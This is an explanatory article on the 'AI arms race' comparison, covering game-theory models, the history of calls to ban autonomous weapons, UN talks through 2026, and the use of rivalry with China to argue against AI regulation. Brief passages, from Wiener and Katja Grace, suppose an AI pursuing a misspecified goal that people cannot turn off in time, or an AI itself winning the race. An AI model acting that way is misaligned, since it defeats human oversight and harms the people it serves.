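# The arms-race comparison in AI and robotics policy: its history, its accuracy and its effects on regulation

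## What does it mean to call AI development an arms race?

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals build up military strength, largely in response to one another. The classic cases are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Since the 2010s, politicians, executives, journalists and researchers have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China as the rivals. Some mean it literally, as a statement about weapons, but many mean more loosely that AI development is a contest in which the main danger is falling behind. That looser usage is the arms-race framing, and people can adopt it whether or not the description is accurate.

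The race framing is older than the current generation of AI systems. *Mainframes* (2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It counted any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies as well as governments, so "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" counted alongside "arms race". The number of articles using such language grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the language to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to argue for a change of course or to criticize the framing itself.

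### Arms races and their relatives

According to James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, the phrase "arms race" became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building ever more powerful warships. It came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons, by which time some critics used it to condemn what they saw as mindless and dangerous waste.

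Political scientists have tried to distinguish arms races from ordinary military build-ups. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at once. The growth has to come from their rivalry and not from domestic causes, and the countries have to be roughly comparable in capability. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but unusually rapid growth in spending or forces is a common criterion. So a country is not in an arms race just because it buys new technology for its army, even with a particular enemy in mind, and Scharre judged in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify.

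The word "race" is misleading in one respect, because an arms race has no finish line where one side wins permanently. Each side is trying to improve its position relative to the other, and the other can always respond by building more weapons. The race ends when one side gives up or runs out of money, when the sides agree to stop, or when they go to war.

A technology race is competition to be first to develop or adopt a technology, which need not be a weapon. Countries that adopt a technology late can fall far behind economically. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which was slow to industrialise, raised its output per person by 7 per cent. AI is more like industrial machinery than a missile. Economists class it as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across the economy, and the Bennett School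 (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, puts it alongside electricity and telecommunications. Countries could therefore be in a high-stakes technology race over AI without being in an arms race.

Countries that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. The standard account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis argues that because no world government exists to enforce promises between states, a policy that would benefit every state if all cooperated may be disastrous for a state that tries it alone. He called the resulting pattern of move and countermove a spiral. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser pointed out a gap in the definition. Making a rival less secure is not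 obviously bad, since it may deter an attack, and the harm comes from how the rival responds.

A security dilemma can arise without a surge in spending. Scharre worries mainly about speed. If one army hands decisions to machines because they react faster, its enemies may feel obliged to do the same, leaving them all with less control over a war than any of them wanted.

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower safety or regulatory standards because each fears losing to others that do. A company or an army that skips some testing can field its system sooner, and its rivals then have to choose between completing their own tests and keeping up. Governments can face the same pressure to cut rules if each expects industry to favour the country with the fewest. Such a race can happen without weapons. It is also not inevitable, because armed forces, as Scharre says, have strong reasons of their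 own to want equipment that works.

### Can rivals agree to stop?

The answer depends on what each rival prefers, and game theory can show those preferences in a table. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back on AI or to race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs only rank each state's preferences, so their exact sizes don't matter. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses these numbers to represent the beliefs of people who favour racing, a view it rejects.

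| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to race alone, R is the reward for mutual restraint, P is the punishment for mutual racing, and S is the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone.

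An agreement alone does not help here, because A and B each gain by breaking it even if each fully believes that the other will keep it. For the agreement to hold, either a penalty must change the payoffs or the two sides must face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round. In the repeated case, each side can hold back for as long as the other does and switch permanently to racing after the first betrayal. The mathematician John Nash observed in the early 1950s that neither side then gains by departing from this plan, provided that both care enough about later rounds.

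The prospects improve if one preference changes, as in the stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers below are the encyclopedia's, with holding back in place of hunting the stag and racing in place of hunting the hare.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
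| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither side now gains by cheating, because if B holds back, A gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. But if B races, A does better by racing too, so there are two stable outcomes, and the parties could end up in the worse one because they lack assurance about each other. For A, holding back is worth 4 times the probability that B holds back, and racing is worth 3 whatever B does, so A should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that B will. A government could therefore sincerely want the agreement and still race because it was only 70 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

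The two games require different kinds of treaty. In a stag hunt, verification (checking compliance by inspection, monitoring or technical means) may be enough, because a state that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification works only if violations are also penalized.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, on the ground that a race raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their revised numbers A still never does worse by racing. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint is now stable, in the sense that neither side gains by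 leaving it, but the game still fits the encyclopedia's definition of a weak prisoner's dilemma. It would be a stag hunt only if racing alone were worse than mutual restraint.

In a 2023 article for TIME, the researcher Katja Grace argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so rushing could leave even those who rush worse off. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprinting can drown everyone. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that the fact that companies and governments are racing does not show that going fast is good for them, even selfishly.

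### Three contests under one name

The phrase "AI race" runs together contests with different entrants and different prizes.

Armed forces compete over military AI, including autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This contest comes closest to an arms race in the strict sense, but it also has no defined end point. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a country could turn a military lead into a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, disabling it permanently, or threatening it with annihilation.

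Companies, meanwhile, compete over products, and a firm that is beaten loses customers. Lewis points out that dozens of private firms are competing for profit, and that revenue and market share are the sensible measures of success. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the winner's lead would last, since users switch easily between models and the leading laboratories change places from month to month, though they acknowledge strong arguments on the other side.

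Another contest, among states or companies, is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some who want to win it also aim for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people across almost all domains. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, and RAND, an American research organisation, treats this competition as a separate security problem. It is the only one of these contests with a plausible finish line. Proponents of racing think that whoever first controls AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this prize in their definition of an AGI race.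 Without it, they say, there would be no goal to reach, just as there is no such thing as a "GDP race".

Whether an AI race has a finish line matters a great deal for regulation. States that deal with each other repeatedly can restrain one another only if they can punish cheating later. If the first state to reach AGI could dominate all the others, they could not punish it for cheating, so a treaty would have to be strict enough to prevent even one successful violation. Companies within one country are easier to restrain because their government can bind them all at once, while nobody has that authority over rival states. Scharre gives the example of stock exchanges, where automated trading contributed to sudden crashes and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast.

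Political rhetoric tends to shift between different kinds of contest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Arbel and Tokson quote, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". That may be right, but it moves from something like market share to military power, and the many steps in between need defending.

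### Frames and analogies

People who call AI development an arms race may be framing it as one or comparing it to past arms races, and the two uses need different kinds of criticism.

Framing an issue means selecting what counts as the problem. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would be no less safe than before. The balance therefore favoured building. Jervis remarks that the memorandum never mentions the fourth possibility, that neither side would build. Leaving out mutual restraint in this way can make the advice lopsided even if every sentence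 in the document is true.

A historical analogy is an inference that what held in a past case will hold in a present one because the two are alike, so evidence can count against it. The Action Plan said that America must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson object that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, whereas AI has no such endpoint. Lewis objects to the nuclear and naval comparisons because anyone could count missiles or battleships, but there are so many statistics about AI that a careful selection will support any story. An analogy can fail on one of these points and hold on another, so each similarity must be judged separately.

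Nobody can refute a frame in quite this way, but one can ask what it leaves out and what people do once they accept it. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race may produce one, as each government's investment looks aggressive to the other and the other's response then seems to confirm the original fear. In the stag hunt, for example, anything that persuades A that B will race can push A's confidence below the 75 per cent it needs. Such concerns have led some scholars to look for better terms. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), propose "geopolitical innovation race", which removes the reference to weapons but still describes a race.

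Those who accept the comparison disagree sharply about what follows from it. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers wrote in an open letter that the key question was whether "to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". They took the danger of a race as a reason for limits. Ten years later the Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", took the race as a reason to remove barriers to innovation and cut red tape. The first payoff table can support both conclusions. The researchers were comparing mutual restraint, which scores 3, with mutual racing, which scores 2. Opponents of regulation have in mind unilateral restraint, which scores 0 and means slowing down or adding safeguards without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Both comparisons can be correct. But a legislature voting on a safety law for its own companies has to decide which one applies, and it cannot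 tell from the words "arms race" whether its rival would follow its example or take advantage of it.

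## How did fear of an arms race become an argument for regulating robots and AI?

The earliest warnings about automated weapons were about control, especially of machines that act faster than anyone can supervise, and had little to do with rivals. The argument that competition would push every army to adopt such machines, so states should agree on limits beforehand, came later. Its best-known version appeared in 2015.

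### Wiener and Joy

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the control problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He looked at programs that learned to play checkers by reviewing past games and adjusting the weight they gave each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer might eventually work out how it had won, but perhaps only long after the game.

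Wiener thought armies would likely use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train the machines on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably end humanity. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country in the process. People couldn't count on stopping it, because with a machine that fast "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

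Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead, and he rejected the assumption that faster progress is always better, but he proposed no treaty or law. His paper also doesn't explain why an army that understood the danger would install the machine anyway. An arms race provides a motive, because a general who expects the enemy to automate may feel unable to wait.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, added competition to the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in Wired magazine. He compared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and argued that the newer technologies were in some ways worse. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials, secret knowledge and large facilities, so few groups can build one. Joy expected that small groups would need only knowledge to cause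 mass destruction with the new technologies. A bomb explodes only once, but he feared that robots and other products of these technologies could keep copying themselves.

Joy's main historical analogy was the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project scientists started work because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, and they continued after Germany surrendered. In 2000, he wrote, there was no such enemy, and the pressure came from markets and from scientists' own competitiveness. His remedy was "relinquishment": giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He conceded that relinquishment would require verification on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on companies' secrets.

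*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic". Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in 1998 had prompted Joy's essay, thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. Joy was imagining that everyone would hold back, but his critics assumed that only conscientious people would. Joy's own premises support his critics, because inspectors would have very little to look for if a small group could do the work without large facilities or rare materials.

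### Sharkey and the robot arms control committee

In a 2007 Guardian article, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, applied these worries to machines that armies already owned and called for international rules on armed robots. Human operators still decided when the robots in Iraq fired, but military planners had said openly that they wanted more autonomous robots. Sharkey's main objection was legal. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh harm to civilians against military gain, and he saw no prospect of a robot doing either reliably.

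That objection would apply even if only one country had armed robots. In a 2008 talk at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Sharkey added another that depends on the robots spreading. He expected terrorists to copy what armies were building, because robot parts were becoming cheap and hobbyists could buy much of what they needed ready-made.

In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted states to discuss banning armed autonomous systems, limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled ones, and banning nuclear weapons on either kind. These proposals resembled Cold War arms control, and Altmann had spent years studying how to limit weapons before armies field them. In 2013 the committee joined human rights groups in launching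 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

The letter that asked whether to start an AI arms race or prevent one came from the Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, which released it at an AI conference on 28 July. The signatories were writing about autonomous weapons, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which people make the targeting decisions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

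1. Autonomous weapons will be feasible "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce raw materials, so all significant military powers will be able to copy and mass-produce them cheaply.
4. Weapons that are cheap and plentiful will reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators who want to control their own people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.
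5. The race would therefore be bad for humanity, and states should ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" before it starts.

The third step in the argument is that autonomous weapons would spread more easily than nuclear weapons. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers small, but no similar constraint would limit the spread of autonomous weapons, which the signatories expected to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

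This argument appeals to the leading powers' self-interest as well as their conscience. The signatories were in effect arguing that a lead gained by racing alone would not last and that its holder would soon face the same weapons in worse hands. If that makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt and a ban can be stable. But a stag hunt requires assurance that others are complying, and governments would struggle to get it because the weapons' low cost, which shortens the lead, also makes cheating hard to detect. The signatories did not explain how anyone would verify compliance. They relied on precedent, noting that chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

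Stop Killer Robots reports that 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the open letter by 15 January 2016. Asaro, who co-founded Sharkey's committee, made the case for a ban to a wider public in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American in the week of the seventieth anniversary of the atomic bombings.

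In August 2017 the heads and founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Their letter was shorter and more urgent. Like Wiener, they warned of wars fought faster than people can comprehend, and they added that hackers could turn the weapons on others. They asked governments to prevent an arms race but did not use the word "ban", though newspapers widely reported that they had called for one. Company founders are credible when they ask for limits on a product, but most of these firms sold civilian products and had little to lose from limits on weapons.

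### "Too late to stop"

In 2016 the historian Edward Geist answered the 2015 letter with an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*. He argued that the race could not be prevented because it had begun long before. The American military had funded AI research from the field's early decades, and in the 1980s its research agency DARPA spent heavily on a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Geist also thought the campaign against autonomous weapons had the wrong target, because some of the most dangerous military uses of AI never select or attack anything. For example, software that helps a commander find the enemy's nuclear missiles could make a first strike look feasible, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. He wanted arms controllers to accept that countries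 would compete and to concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes.

Weapons already on the market supported his argument. Israel had been exporting the Harpy since the 1990s, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it with no further human decision. The signatories could reply that a weapon that targets radars is very different from one that targets people. That difference is a good reason for a narrower ban, but it was already too late to ban the whole category "before deployment".

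A related objection is that autonomy is a feature of a weapon, not a separate kind of weapon. Two drones with the same hardware may run different software, so that one waits for a pilot's command and the other attacks by itself. An inspector counting the drones could not tell which was which, and the owner could change the software afterward. In a 2015 IEEE Spectrum article replying to the letter, the journalist Evan Ackerman concluded that no declaration could stop people from building such machines and that the effort would be better spent on making armed robots behave ethically.

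The robot arms control committee had anticipated part of this objection. In a 2013 working paper, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed that armies keep tamper-proof records of each attack, showing that a person had authorised it, for inspectors to examine if someone alleged a violation. Inspectors would then check how a weapon had been used instead of the weapon itself. This might work between governments that expect to live with a treaty for decades. It would not reveal a secret stock of software kept ready for a major war, the case that most worries military planners, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

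### The UN talks, 2014 to 2026

Governments took up the question of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they had used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Its members, now 128 states, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Informal meetings of experts began in May 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate anything beyond these principles.

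The next mandate, from 2023, was worded to keep all participants in the talks. It directed the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The group's Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries supported that view.

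By then the United States was moving the other way. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and diplomats reported that both the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to the draft (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The United States argued that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) already provides a framework, so states need something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. Shortly before the decisive November conference, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States wanted five more years of talks leading to a non-binding agreement.

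The majority wanted to go much faster. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by seven countries for a draft treaty in 2027, and a later proposal from Peru's ambassador that allowed until 2028. It also reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

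The conference ended early on 21 November 2026, with members giving the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Whether the rules will be binding will be decided at the end of the process, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Britain, France and Germany had arrived with a proposal to leave that open. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). One diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Farge the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

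The United States and Russia said that existing law is enough, and Russia also cited an earlier paper of its own asking the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither is reported to have argued that a treaty would help a rival win. In AFP's reading, countries with the technology don't want to be constrained. If so, they have not accepted the 2015 letter's claim that their lead would be brief. Most other governments appear to find the case for rules persuasive, but the talks require consensus, so the governments that remain unpersuaded determine how fast they move.

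### Which predictions came true?

The signatories' timing was good. In June 2026 the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a test of autonomous drones near Bakhmut about two years earlier. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* ("For the first time a Ukrainian AI drone has killed Russians on the battlefield"; Сизов, 2026) reports that the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them on their own. The developers later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. This is one developer's account, and the deaths were inferred from the aftermath. Ukraine has not widely adopted the method.

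The evidence for a Russian case is more physical, although it too comes from a party to the war. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes"), which cites the New York Times. Inside they found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

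That module is relevant to the prediction about cheap materials. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that it is available through resale markets. Governments cannot buy plutonium for a bomb this way. The signatories were right that an army could build these weapons from ordinary components, but very few factories can make advanced chips, so there is more scope for controlling supply than the letter suggested.

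They were less accurate about how the race would start, expecting a major power to push ahead and others to follow. In Ukraine, much of the pressure toward autonomy has come from the fighting itself. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is still useful without that link. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, calls the result a race, which is a fair description of the moves and countermoves. But any ban would have had to survive a war in which each side had an immediate reason to break it.

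The prediction about terrorists and warlords remains unproven. Both cases above involve national armies. The Straits Times reports the use of semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Sudan and the Middle East, so the technology is spreading beyond the largest military powers, but this is not evidence of a black market in weapons that select their own targets. The signatories gave no date for their prediction, so ten years without its coming true would not disprove it either.

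The three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia give only limited support to Sharkey's doubts about whether machines can tell civilians from soldiers. The civilians died because the drone hit a wall, which can also happen with a human pilot. To judge whether machines are worse than humans at telling civilians from soldiers, researchers would need to compare many attacks of both kinds, and armies do not publish such records.

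Geist was right that a ban would not arrive in time. His alternative has fared little better, because the powers that resist a ban have also been reluctant to accept any binding rules. Some campaigners still argue for acting early. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative to shape the technology "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". But for autonomous drones, at least, the experts who meet in 2027 will be writing rules for weapons that armies have already tried in combat. Thöni told AFP that their task is to work out which of these weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate.

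## How did the same comparison become an argument against regulation?

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Some Americans reasoned that if a race had already begun, Washington should help its own side, or at least not slow it down. This was the opposite of the conclusion in the open letters.

### From China's plan to a Californian bill

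At first the people who invoked Chinese competition mostly wanted money and attention. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

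Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing also opposed antitrust action, saying that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The same argument can be made against almost any rule that costs an American company money. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, it became one of the key arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

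In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. None of these requests was an argument against regulation, and export controls are themselves a form of it, though they restrict trade with China and don't govern safety practices in the United States.

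In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

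The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay that presented the stakes as survival rather than market share. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. The essay mainly argued for building, but a reader who accepts its premise will find almost any delay too dangerous. Shortly afterward Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion.

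### The argument reaches the White House

Joe Biden's officials feared losing to China too, and Axios reported that the subject came up in every background conversation with them. Yet Biden issued an executive order with safeguards for AI, so a government can accept the race framing and still regulate.

Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international AI summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned of authoritarian regimes using AI for military and surveillance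 purposes.

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to a White House request for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. The company described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and the publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document. OpenAI argued that state laws could weaken both competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. It also cited China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The White House published the plan in July. It opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and it discouraged state regulation.

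Trump has since repeatedly made the argument himself. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he said separate state rules would let China gain ground. In May 2026 he called off signing an order on vetting powerful AI systems, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump pulls back AI vetting order, citing fears of losing lead* (2026). A month later his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

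On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) lists leaders at Google as supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails without naming any, and that he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces".

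Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, told the executives that they were setting the pace and could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the president's position. If China would pull ahead as soon as American companies slowed down, the agreement Sacks suggested would be disastrous. If the companies could safely slow down by agreement, it is unclear why a law that slowed them would be so dangerous.

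Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed later that month to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders meeting in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that days earlier his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

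### Who gained from it

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the fullest study of how the technology industry used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper and compares what companies said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with what they stood to gain. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, for example, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into warfare wins. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race and warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

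This method can show who used the argument and what they asked for, but not whether they believed it or whether politicians would have acted differently without it. The article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere.

The article's funding also matters. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Another of the paper's authors, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer, so the article does not independently confirm the paper. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which the article names among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's policy on China, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million, so it has interests on several sides of the story. The article discloses all this. Many of its examples are public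 statements that anyone can check, but its judgments about motive call for more caution.

The industry did not always agree on policy. Anthropic and Nvidia both invoked American leadership, but Anthropic supported tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called them "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. By September 2026, some of the executives who had helped to popularise the idea of a race were asking for a slowdown, and the president was using that idea to argue against them.

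### The case for racing at its best

The argument may be correct even if it makes its advocates rich. In its best version, safety is the reason for wanting a lead.

Suppose one country is twelve months ahead of its rival and needs four months to make a new system safe. It can pause for those four months and still be eight months ahead. A country that is level with its rival can't pause without falling behind, and will be tempted to release the system untested. Someone who cares about safety should therefore want the more careful country to have a long lead, and should be wary of rules that use up that lead on paperwork.

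A country that leads in AI can also set terms for others. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a much stronger military alliance. More modestly, a country whose models and chips everyone uses can make its safety standards a condition of sale.

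Finally, restraint by one side may achieve nothing. If an American company delays a dangerous system and a Chinese company releases a similar one a few months later, the world faces much the same risk, and the United States has less influence over what happens next. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". This outcome is the zero in the prisoner's dilemma table, the payoff for holding back while the rival races.

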